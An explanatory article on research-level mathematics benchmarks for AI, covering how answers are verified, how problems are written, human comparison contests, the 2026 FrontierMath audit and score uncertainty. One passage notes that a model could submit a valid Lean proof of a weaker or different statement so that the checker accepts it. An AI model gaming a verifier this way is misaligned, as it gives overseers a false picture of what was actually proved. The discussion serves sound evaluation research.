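# Frontier mathematics benchmarks: what verified solutions show about AI capability

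## What is a frontier mathematics benchmark, and what counts as a verified solution?

A frontier mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems at or near research level, with a fixed scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) presented the best-known one, *FrontierMath*, in November 2024 on behalf of Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI. It contains several hundred original problems, each of which typically takes specialists hours or days to solve.

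Nearly all the systems tested are language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. They answer a question by generating text one word at a time. A reasoning model is a language model with additional training in working through a problem before answering. OpenAI says its 2024 model o1 can produce a long chain of thought, a written series of intermediate steps, before it responds. The evidence on such steps was mixed at first. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) found that models did worse on competition problems when they wrote out a solution before the answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite on easier problems. A model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) got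 20.6% of them right when it wrote out the steps first, but only 5.2% when it had to give the answer at once. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) later reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes successful attempts more likely, and with more time spent on each problem.

### Why mathematics, and which tests came before

Test makers use mathematics partly because a program can often check an answer instantly, whereas grading in many other fields requires subjective judgment or an expensive experiment, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out. Yang-Hui He, a mathematician who has written FrontierMath problems, adds in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that AI companies want to sell products whose output customers can verify, and that mathematics is the cleanest place to demonstrate this. Mathematical problems also range from primary-school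 sums to questions that have gone unsolved for a century, so test makers can usually find harder problems when the current ones become too easy.

Test makers have often had to write harder tests as models improved. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021, contains 8,500 school word problems of two to eight steps (four batches of two dozen cookies, shared among 16 people, come to six each). According to the newspaper Mint, children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on such problems and OpenAI's model scored 55%. MATH, from the same year, contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested got between 3.0% and 6.9% of them right, while a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 out of a sample of 20. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, on the trend of the time, a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup>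 parameters to reach 40%, which was impractical, so they called for new algorithms. In September 2024 o1 scored 94.8%, and OpenAI wrote that MATH and GSM8K no longer separated the best models. Developers had by then turned to harder competitions. Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points on the 2024 olympiad, a silver-medal standard, and 35 points, a gold, in 2025. FrontierMath appeared between those two results, and none of the six models in its first evaluation solved more than 2% of it. Epoch AI added a set of still harder problems, Tier 4, in 2025. According to Yang-Hui He, the best models had reached about 90% on it by the summer of 2026. Some newer tests therefore consist of open problems, which have no known published solution. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised and gave five AI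 systems $300 per problem. The best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 3%, and the other four scored zero.

### Three ways to verify a solution

A verifier determines whether a submitted solution counts as correct. It may be a program that compares answers, an expert who referees a written proof, or a proof assistant that checks a formal one. The problem of finding the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 199, shows how they differ.

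The sum is 10,000. Posed this way, the question is a final-answer problem, scored only on its end result. A program compares the model's answer with the 10,000 in the answer key (the list of reference answers). It needs notation rules so that 10000 and 100² also pass; MATH, for instance, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. The program doesn't check how the model reached its answer. One model may have added all hundred numbers. Another may have computed that 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 give 1, 4 and 9, extended the pattern of squares to 100² without a reason for it to hold, and given that as its answer. Both get full marks, while a model that finds a perfect general argument and then miscalculates 100² as 1,000 gets none. If the key is wrong, the program rejects the right answer.

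Test makers know about this weakness. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and *FrontierMath* requires "guessproof" problems, whose answers are so large or complicated that a solver is very unlikely to guess them without doing the mathematics. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) still questions how well such tests measure reasoning, no matter how hard the problems are. The format also limits which problems a test can include. According to *USA* (2026), when the testing group MathArena turned a 2026 student competition into a benchmark, it left out the problems that called for proofs or constructions.

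A program can sometimes check a solution without an answer key. For example, if the task is to find consecutive odd numbers that add up to 10,000, the program only needs to add up the numbers the model submits. It will accept both 4,999 + 5,001 and the hundred odd numbers from 1 to 199. Problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check in this way have a generator–verifier gap, and a program can mark them even if nobody has solved them yet. But most open problems require a proof of a general statement, as Adamczewski and Bloom observe, so there is no object to test.

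For a referee, the example has to become a statement to prove: the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², for every *n*. Spotting the pattern in 1, 4 and 9 now gets little credit. One proof starts with *n* = 1, where the claim holds because 1 = 1². If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². So the claim also holds for *n* + 1, and therefore for every *n*. An expert would accept this, and would probably also accept a drawing in which each odd number forms an L-shaped border around the previous square. Referees let routine steps pass and can give credit for nearly correct work. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the experts who marked olympiad-style proofs could give any whole mark from 0 to 7, with 6 as the guideline for a solution with minor errors.

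Referees are slow and make mistakes. Yang-Hui He remarks that some papers in the best journals are wrong. First Proof, a project that sets unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research, needed a pool of thirty referees for 39 submissions in its second round. The Ramanujan Challenge, a number theory contest that ran in July and August 2026, drew 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of written proofs. Its organisers also tried language models as graders. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models, working without special aids, agreed with the experts on 66.2% of their verdicts on written proofs. That is well below the agreement a benchmark needs from its verifier, even though agreement is harder to reach with three grades than with two.

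A proof assistant is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The one that matters most here is Lean. Someone, or some model, first has to translate the problem into code, which is called formalization. In Lean the general claim about odd numbers reads:

`theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2`

The index *i* runs from 0 to *n* − 1, so 2*i* + 1 gives the first *n* odd numbers. A complete proof comes next in the same language, and Lean accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms and already proven results. Lean can't check the drawing with the L-shaped borders until somebody turns it into code. Because Lean checks every step, Sorani and colleagues put it at the top of what they call a "trust spectrum", above algebra software, with numerical checks at the bottom.

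Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. If the task is to prove a claim for every *n*, a model could formalize only the case *n* = 100, which the computer can settle by addition, and Lean would correctly accept the proof. *QEDBENCH* (2026) gives this as a reason for preferring human graders, since a model may submit a valid formal proof of a weaker or different statement, and it takes an expert to notice. *Turing Agent* (2026) also separates the correctness of the formal proof from the match between the formal statement and the original claim. Lean still greatly reduces the reader's work, because a person has to inspect only the definitions, the axioms and the statement. Lean also does not check whether the proof is new or illuminating.

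### From a correct solution to a claim about ability

All of these checks concern the solution. People who cite benchmark results usually want to know something about the system that produced it, and that takes a chain of further claims:

1. The solution is correct.
2. The system found it under the stated conditions.
3. The system would solve similar problems.
4. The system has a broader ability, such as skill at research mathematics.
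5. A newer model has more of that ability than an older one.

Psychologists face the same difficulty with tests for people, and they use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes one influential approach, which is to look for the evidence and assumptions that connect a measurement with its interpretation and use. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) sorts the research on AI tests by how far each work gets in the inference from measurement to use.

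In a hypothetical case, a company reports that its new model has calculated how many ways dominoes can cover a certain large board with some squares cut out. The answer is a 30-digit integer. The model's answer matches the key, and two mathematicians recompute the number and get the same result, so the solution is correct.

The company's staff ran the model 200 times and reported the run that matched the key, but the company says that the model needed one attempt. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. Researchers call this figure pass@200, and it is a legitimate measure as long as nobody presents it as the result of a single try. A user without the key would have 200 answers and no obvious way to choose among them. Real scores also rise with repeated attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school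 examination, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64, and 93% when a trained scoring function picked from 1,000. The stated conditions must also include the harness, which is the software around the model (its prompt, tools, memory and way of submitting answers), and the budget of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), money or time. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports 23 correct answers out of 48 on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, in a run that Epoch AI carried out without showing the developers the problems. The system had no limit on model calls or tokens, unlike the systems in Epoch's usual evaluations, so its 48% is not directly comparable with their scores.

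Suppose the model did need only one attempt, but the count for the board was in a thesis that the company had used for training. The model may still fail when the board is one row wider. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. *When2Think* (2026) recounts that some test problems from MATH, a well-known test, ended up in the training set PRM-800K, and that researchers then set 500 problems apart as MATH-500. A held-out set is a group of problems that test makers keep from a developer as an independent check. FrontierMath has one because OpenAI, which paid for 300 of its questions, had access to the solutions except for 50 that Epoch AI withheld.

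A model might count domino tilings correctly on boards of every shape and still be unable to prove anything general about them, because one technique, a short program that works through the board column by column, may be enough for all such counts. Overfitting is improvement on a test, or on one kind of test, that exceeds the improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes two faults that make scores misleading: a test can leave out part of the ability, or its results can depend on something irrelevant to it. A benchmark's label is a poor guide to which ability it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings on tests of supposedly different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, correlated as strongly as rankings on tests of the same ability.

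A high score on problems with known, numerical answers is weak evidence for a success rate across mathematical research. From scores of about 90% on Tier 4, Yang-Hui He concludes that AI can solve the generic well-defined research problem, in any branch of mathematics, 90% of the time. But Tier 4 problems, by his own description, must have a single exact number as their answer, and their authors know that number in advance. On Epoch AI's separate collection of open problems, he counts ten solved out of 49, five of them by AI alone. This lower rate does not prove him wrong, because those problems are harder by design and Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of them have no solution of the required form.

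An older model had failed on the domino problem, but it had one attempt and could not run programs, while the new model had 200 attempts and a Python environment. With the same help, the older model might have found the number too. Testing both under equal conditions would show whether it could, but even a fair test can't distinguish two models that solve nearly every problem. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models, as GSM8K and MATH were by the time FrontierMath appeared.

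## How are research-level problems with checkable answers made?

Research-level benchmarks need problems that take a specialist days to solve but that a program can mark in seconds. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, olympiad question writers and Fields Medal winners. Besiroglu and colleagues require each problem to be new and unpublished, and the chance of guessing its answer to be below 1%. The answer must also be definite and checkable by a program, such as an exact integer, a matrix, or a formula written in SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

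The problem must be new, but its solution may use any published theorem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may search the web because the problems are not public and solvers may consult papers. Some problems require adapting an obscure result, but none can be answered just by looking something up.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that suit an advanced graduate student, while Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Since a revision in June 2026, Tiers 1–3 have had 295 problems and Tier 4 has had 43. *AI co-mathematician* quotes Epoch AI's description of Tier 4 problems as short research projects, some of which AI might not solve for decades. The best models now solve most Tier 4 problems.

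In Research in Poland (2025), Bartosz Naskręcki of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań described writing a Tier 4 problem. The answer had to be a very large number so that a model could not hit on it by accident, and his documented solution takes 13 pages. At a two-day meeting in Berkeley, the problem writers tested their problems on advanced models, refined those the models solved too easily, and discarded many. InsideHook's *30 Mathematicians Took on AI in a Battle for the Ages* reports that mathematicians could earn $7,500 for each problem OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve. This way of choosing problems partly explains why models score so badly on new benchmarks. If a problem is kept only when current models fail on it, those models will score low even if they are close to solving it.

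### A polynomial of degree 19

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* gives full solutions to several public problems. One of them, from the second-hardest of five difficulty levels, asks for a polynomial *p* of degree 19 for which *p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*) has at least three factors, not all of them linear. The expression always has the factor *x* − *y*, because it equals zero when *x* = *y*. For most polynomials, what remains does not factor any further, so there are only two factors. For *p*(*x*) = *x*<sup>19</sup>, all the factors are linear.

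A smaller case shows what to look for. If *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − 3*x*, then

*p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*) = (*x* − *y*)(*x*² + *xy* + *y*² − 3).

This cubic is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial. Substituting *x* = 2 cos *θ* turns the degree-*n* polynomial in this family into 2 cos *nθ*. So for degree 19, with *y* = 2 cos *φ*, the two sides are equal whenever *θ* and *φ* differ by a multiple of one nineteenth of a full turn. A difference of zero gives the line *x* = *y*, and the other differences give nine curves of degree two, for a total of ten factors.

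The published solution is longer because it also proves that no other kind of polynomial works. The proof is based on how the 19 solutions of *p*(*x*) = *z* change places as *z* moves around certain special points. A theorem that Burnside published in 1911 restricts the possible groups of these rearrangements when the degree is prime. Counting the special points then rules out everything except the Chebyshev polynomial and its stretched or shifted copies.

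Those copies would spoil the automatic check, since infinitely many polynomials would be correct. The author therefore requires *p* to contain only odd powers, have real coefficients, start with *x*<sup>19</sup> and include the term −19*x*. Only one polynomial meets all these conditions. The model has to submit *p*(19), which is 1876572071974094803391179.

Nobody will guess this 25-digit number. A solver who used only the leading term, 19<sup>19</sup>, would be about 5% too high, with around 10<sup>23</sup> whole numbers between that estimate and the answer. But the size of the answer protects only against blind guessing. A solver who remembers that Chebyshev polynomials factor in this way can skip Burnside's theorem and the proof of uniqueness, fit the coefficients, and compute the right number.

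Other public answers are much smaller. One problem defines a sequence of integers and asks for the smallest prime *p*, with remainder 4 when divided by 7, for which the sequence extends to a continuous function on the *p*-adic integers, a number system built around divisibility by *p*. The answer is 9811. Only about 200 primes below 10,000 have that remainder, so a blind guess among them has about a 0.5% chance of being right. That satisfies the 1% rule, but a short program can test each of these primes for a repeating pattern that continuity requires.

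### From review to score

Other mathematicians review each problem before it enters the benchmark. They check the answer, look for ambiguities, rate the difficulty, and search for shortcuts that would let a solver get the answer without doing the mathematics. They still missed many errors, which Epoch AI corrected in 2026.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* contains the instructions that every model receives. The model can reason at length and run Python programs, each for up to 30 seconds. To answer, it submits a Python function named `answer()`, which takes no input and returns an object of the required type, often an integer. For the polynomial, this would do:

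```
def answer():
    a, b = 2, 19
    for _ in range(18):
        a, b = b, 19 * b - a
    return b
```

It uses the fact that each polynomial in the family equals *x* times the previous one minus the one before that. The function may run for up to 30 seconds, so a model can leave the last calculation to the function. Each attempt is limited to 1,000,000 tokens, including what the model reads and writes. Once the model has used 660,000, it must submit an answer in its next message. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing. The instructions ask the model to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation does not affect the score.

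Repeated runs give some indication of how well the rule against guessing works. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes a test on ten problems from Tiers 1–3 that GPT-5 had failed in all 32 runs. GPT-5 tried each problem 100 more times and never got one right. If each attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding by luck, about ten of those 1,000 attempts should have succeeded. This evidence is limited because the ten came from problems that no model had ever solved, which are probably the hardest to guess, and because a model may keep making the same bad guess.

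### What an answer of this kind leaves out

Like any final-answer test, FrontierMath does not assess proofs. It also cannot assess a useful new definition, a conjecture, or a theory that connects two fields. Even a theorem may not fit the format. The interesting result behind the example above is that every polynomial of prime degree with this property is a Chebyshev polynomial in disguise, but the benchmark records only the value of one such polynomial at 19. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* acknowledges that its tests, which included FrontierMath, provide little evidence of whether a model can make interesting conjectures, generalise existing results, or apply a technique from one field to a seemingly unrelated one.

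Authors sometimes have to change a research question before it has a checkable answer. The public problem in the highest difficulty level started from a question about primes. For a prime *p*, one can count how many 2s must be multiplied together before the product leaves remainder 1 on division by *p*, and do the same with 3s. The question was for what share of primes the count for 2 is larger. Mathematicians can answer such questions only by assuming an unproved generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, which they need to show that certain error terms stay small. The problem's author therefore replaced the two counts with modified versions for which the error terms disappear, and asked for the first seven decimals of the resulting share. A solver still needs a good deal of algebraic number theory to find the formulas and a program to evaluate them, but no longer needs the hypothesis.

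Critics suspect that this happens often, and that authors who need a numerical answer tend to write problems that can be solved by calculation. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 essay by a former olympiad medallist, argues this from experience. He had helped choose problems for competitions with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to come up with creative ones. He saw no reason in principle why a creative problem couldn't have a numerical answer, but he thought that in practice the main idea of a problem in these competitions is usually obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar ones, and the difficulty lies in calculating correctly.

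His main evidence was OpenAI's model o3-mini. OpenAI reported that it solved 32% of FrontierMath with the help of Python, yet to his knowledge it could not solve a single recent olympiad problem, and it did somewhat worse on Hungarian school competitions than he had at about fifteen. The comparison was uneven, since he had used the ordinary chat window and made a few attempts per problem, while FrontierMath's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, replied that OpenAI had given the model far more time to reason than the public could. Newer systems reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad that same summer. Since models can now do both kinds of problem, their results are no longer evidence that one kind is easier, but the two may still test different skills.

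A contributor to FrontierMath partly agreed with the essay. He had treated resistance to guessing as a critical constraint when writing his own problems, but another author, Daniel Litt, had said that he did not fully take the requirement into account. The problems also differ in how much they depend on breadth of knowledge or depth of skill. On this view, some of the benchmark's problems need real ideas and others don't, and an outsider who sees a score of 30% or 60% can't tell which kind the model solved.

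The models' own working gives more direct evidence. In *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 of o3-mini's attempts at FrontierMath problems, 13 of which had reached the right answer. In a substantial minority of those 13, the model had skipped part of the intended reasoning. In one case it spotted a pattern and used it to get the correct result without trying to prove it. In most of the 13, though, it solved the problem as intended. This supports the critics' claim that shortcuts exist, at least for o3-mini, but shortcuts don't explain most of its score.

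### How well do people do?

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who looked at some of FrontierMath's hardest problems in 2024, thought that without a real expert in the area, solving them would take a graduate student in a related field working with an AI system and algebra software. FrontierMath covers so many areas that no single person could do well on all of it. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest that Epoch AI held at MIT in 2025 to get a human score for comparison.

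About forty people took part, roughly half of them strong undergraduates and half specialists, in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Seven were general, and sixteen were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics or number theory. Teams could use the internet and write code, but could not ask an AI system for help. Epoch AI chose problems that required less background knowledge or suited the participants, because it wanted to compare reasoning rather than knowledge, and models already know more than any mathematician. It offered prizes of up to $1,000.

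The average team solved 19% of the problems and o4-mini solved 22%. On 23 problems, that is a little over four against five, so the result was nearly a tie. Together, the eight teams solved 35% of the problems, including every one that o4-mini solved. The 35% overstates human performance in this comparison because it combines eight teams' attempts while the model had one, and the 19% understates it because no team had specialists in all four advanced fields. Epoch AI estimated the human score on the contest problems at between 20% and 30%.

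Human scores on the whole benchmark, which had a larger share of easier problems, are harder to estimate. Adjusting for difficulty raised the human figures to about 30% and 52%. Epoch AI itself doubted this method because it would have given o4-mini 37% on the full benchmark, when the model actually scored 19%.

The time limit matters even more. Five people with 4.5 hours have 22.5 person-hours, or about one per problem, while a specialist typically needs several hours or even days. Survey respondents spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, and o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. The contest therefore measures what good mathematicians can do in an afternoon. Models have since far surpassed that level, but the contest can't show how they compare with specialists who have a week.

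A second contest points to the same limit. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SOOHAK*, gave 79 problems to five teams of five people, again for 4.5 hours and without AI. Together the teams solved 50.6% of them, and only Gemini 3 Pro did better, with 60.8%. The team of researchers with doctorates scored lower than the best undergraduate teams, whose members had trained for olympiads. Son and colleagues attribute this to the format, which rewards quick solutions across many fields, rather than to a lack of ability. Conditions also varied between sessions, so small differences between the teams mean little. Still, if experienced researchers score lower than undergraduates on research-level problems, the test probably rewards something other than research skill, at least under time pressure.

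### Three benchmarks from 2026

Three newer projects kept checkable answers but changed how they select problems. Soohak, the benchmark behind the second contest, contains 439 problems by 64 mathematicians (68 according to the paper's introduction). *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) has 100 questions from 49 mathematicians, most of them collected during a three-day workshop in May. *RIEMANN-BENCH* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) contains 25 problems that typically took their authors weeks to solve.

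| | Soohak | Benchmarks in Leipzig | Riemann-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 340 "Challenge" problems and 99 ill-posed ones | 100 | 25 |
| Main hurdle for a new problem | Large open models must fail (for most Challenge problems) | At most three of five leading models may succeed | Two experts must solve it from scratch |
| What marks the answer | A language model with the key | Two language models with the key | A program |
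| Best first score | 30% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 44% (GPT-5.5) | 6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Best later score | none published | 91% (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro) | none published |

The South Korean science ministry funded Soohak as an elimination test in a competition between developers of national AI models. Its organisers paid between $36 and $3,623 for each accepted problem. Contributors described two ways of writing hard problems. Some took a question they had recently been thinking about, with a key step that a professional mathematician could work out but nobody had published. Others started from a specialised research paper. As models got better at finding such papers, contributors had to combine ideas from several.

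On the Challenge problems, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 30.4% over three attempts, GPT-5 26.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 10.4%. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) reached 13.9%. Son and colleagues take this as a sign that open-weight models do worse on unpublished mathematics. But the organisers had filtered out problems that several open-weight models could solve, which lowers those models' scores in particular. The comparison among the three closed models is fairer. They all date from 2025, so 30% was not the limit of what AI could do by October 2026.

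The 99 remaining problems test whether a model notices that a question is flawed, which FrontierMath and other benchmarks with only well-posed problems don't test. Mathematicians often run into such questions. The problems come from submissions that reviewers had rejected because they contained a contradiction, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. A model gets the point only if it identifies the flaw. The best of the eleven models, the open-weight GLM-5, averaged 49.5%. It found the flaw at least once in three attempts for 74% of the problems, so it could often find flaws but didn't do so reliably. More reasoning time raised scores on the Challenge problems but not on these.

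The organisers in Leipzig asked for questions with a unique, "unguessable" answer, which could also be a polynomial or a formula with parameters. One question was how many arrangements of 20 numbers avoid two given patterns and have exactly 30 pairs in the wrong order. Contributors could use only publicly accessible results, though many would have preferred to ask about their current research. Some found it hard to make their answers unguessable because their questions turned out to have only a few possible answers.

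In May 2026 GPT-5.5 solved 44 of the questions in one attempt each, and no model solved 41 of them. Four months later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved 91, and only one question had never been solved by any model. Stump and colleagues conclude that exercises based on published research have reached their limit as a test of the best models, though they still separate weaker ones, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solved 41.

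The jump from 44 to 91 overstates the progress, because the September models could search the web and run code, while the May models could do neither. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with a code interpreter and 68 without one, at a slightly lower effort setting. The questions, though not the answers, had also been online since June, before any of the September models came out. The best May model had already reached 75 when given 20 attempts per question. Weaker May models, also given 20 attempts, had solved two of the four questions that no model solved in September.

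Riemann-Bench has the strictest check on its answer key. Two experts who have not seen the author's solution must each derive the answer independently. The problems are secret, apart from a summary of one, which an expert estimated would take 40 to 50 hours of work. The summarized problem is to count the different algebraic structures that satisfy three conditions. One model misread the conditions, invented a theorem and a reference for it, and answered 2<sup>299</sup>, which is wrong by many orders of magnitude.

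Garre and colleagues ran each model 100 times per problem, with code, search and no limit on tokens. The best models averaged 6%, from which the researchers concluded that research-level mathematics remained largely beyond current systems. The repeated runs make the average on these 25 problems quite precise, but they don't make the problems representative of research. The conclusion is also dated, because the researchers did not test GPT-5.5 or any later model. In May, GPT-5.5 solved 44 of the Leipzig questions in a single attempt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models in their tests, solved 15 under the same conditions.

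## How accurate is a reported score?

Mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before it entered the benchmark, yet in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of them. Earlier scores therefore reflected mistakes in the benchmark as well as the models' ability. Even with a perfect answer key, a score depends on the number of problems, the number of attempts, and the software and budget the testers give the model.

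### The FrontierMath audit

Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, meaning fatal ambiguities in the statement, mistakes in the answer key, or faults in the program that compares answers. It collected the errors it found and fixed them in periodic updates. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems in Tiers 1–3.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two more faulty Tier 4 problems, found in January 2026. One had a fault in its grading program, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The other was misstated, which made the old answers useless. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Epoch AI also found a misstated problem in the public set. Several models had correctly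 answered the question as written, with 281718171540, but had received no credit.

An error in a problem's statement doesn't always stop a solver. The first public example problem, a question about prime numbers, was online for about four months before a reader told the author that one of its formulas made no sense. The author agreed but had heard that models tried approaches leading to approximately correct answers, so they had apparently inferred the intended problem.

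The full audit began after OpenAI found more errors than it had expected while testing its models, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked one by one. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were valid.

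The final count was higher, with 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) corrected or removed. For version 2, released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. The share affected was 38% in Tier 4, the hardest tier, and 43% in Tiers 1–3.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". They are critical in this format because one missed case in a long derivation changes the final number. Epoch AI's changelog lists the repairs by tier but doesn't separate unclear statements from wrong answers. The difference matters for old scores because a model can sometimes guess what an unclear statement means, but a model that solves the problem correctly can't match a wrong 25-digit answer.

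### What wrong keys do to a score

If a share *e* of the answer keys is wrong, and a correct solution never matches a wrong key, a perfect solver scores 1 − *e*. A model that can solve a share *a* of all problems, and does equally well on those with right and wrong keys, scores *a*(1 − *e*). With *e* = 0.42, the perfect solver scores 58%, and a model that can solve half the problems scores 29%.

The real ceiling on version 1 was probably somewhat higher than 58%, because some of the 147 faulty problems must have had unclear statements that a model could interpret correctly. The ceiling was still low enough to change the meaning of some older results. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled all its Tiers 1–3 runs from many models and found that, between them, they had solved 165 of the 290 private problems, or 57%. It allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems, estimated that the models might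 reach 70% with many more attempts, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach.

In Tiers 1–3, 43% of the problems turned out to be faulty, which puts the ceiling for correct answers at 57%, exactly the share that the models of 2025 had together been credited with solving. Many of the problems that seemed too hard for them were probably ones for which the correct answer earned no credit. The models probably also got credit for some faulty problems, in which case they had not solved every problem with a valid key.

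GPT-5.5's reported scores give a rough idea of how much the repairs changed results on Tier 4. It scored 35% on version 1 (about 17 of 48 private problems) and 73% on version 2 (about 30 of 41). The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the version 2 score at about 75%, which would be 31 of 41.

Epoch AI removed seven of the 48 private problems and corrected at most twelve others, so at least 29 stayed the same. If all 17 of GPT-5.5's original solutions were to those 29 problems, removing the seven would raise its score from 35% to 41% with no new solutions. If it also solved the twelve corrected problems at the same rate as the 29 unchanged ones, it would gain seven more solutions and reach 24 of 41, or 59%. If it solved all twelve, it would reach 29 of 41, or 71%.

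On these assumptions, the repairs account for 7 to 12 of the 13 additional solutions. At least one must have another explanation, such as a luckier run, a higher reasoning-effort setting or a different harness. The true number may be near the top of that range, because GPT-5.5 had helped find the errors and may have detected some by solving the problem and getting a different answer.

### Did the audit favour the models that took part?

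A model is more likely to miss a wrong answer key when it can't solve the problem itself, and the errors it misses can put other models at a disadvantage.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, 40 of which have wrong answer keys. Models A and B can each solve half of the problems, but the two halves are independent. Both models score 30 at first, because 20 of the problems each can solve have wrong keys. Model A is then used to check the benchmark. It finds the 20 wrong keys on problems it can solve, and mathematicians correct them. Model A's score rises to 50, its true level. Model B can solve only ten of those 20 problems, so its score rises to 40. The models are now ten points apart, even though they are equally good and every correction was right.

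Human reviewers don't remove this bias if they check only the problems that the models flag. When the models make the same mistake as a problem's author, their answers match the wrong key. The problem isn't flagged, so the reviewers miss it too, and the models keep getting credit for a wrong answer.

The bias was probably smaller in FrontierMath than in this example. The screening used models from two rival companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Different models also tend to solve the same problems. Epoch AI had sorted its 2025 runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 problems solved by then had been solved in at least two of the groups. Model B would therefore benefit from most of the corrections that model A prompted. Epoch AI also reports that the rankings on version 2 are similar to the old ones. A more direct test would compare the gains of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models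 on the new version with those of Google's models, since the screening used no Google model.

Later results have removed most of the doubt about the remaining Tier 4 answer keys. According to 量子位, by 12 September 2026 at least one model had solved every problem. When a model and a problem's author arrive at the same very large number, it is almost certainly right, unless the model had seen the answer or both made the same mistake.

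### How much can chance change a score?

Even with correct keys, a model might have scored differently on another set of problems of the same kind. If the problems are a random sample from a large pool, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* problems is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score that the model would get on the whole pool. Version 2 has 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 41 in Tier 4, which gives these standard errors in percentage points:

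| Score | 41 problems (Tier 4) | 285 problems (Tiers 1–3) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| 73% | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| 88% | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| 97.6% | 2.4 | 0.9 |

Epoch AI prints errors of this size next to its scores. On version 1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% ± 3% on Tiers 1–3 and 19% ± 6% on Tier 4, and the formula gives the same errors after rounding. A range that would contain the true rate about 95% of the time extends about twice as far in each direction, so the 19% on Tier 4 is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 30%.

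The formula becomes unreliable near 100%. For a model that solved all 41 problems, it would give an error of zero, even though the model could still fail a similar problem. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% is 40 correct answers out of 41, and an exact calculation gives a 95% range that starts at about 87%.

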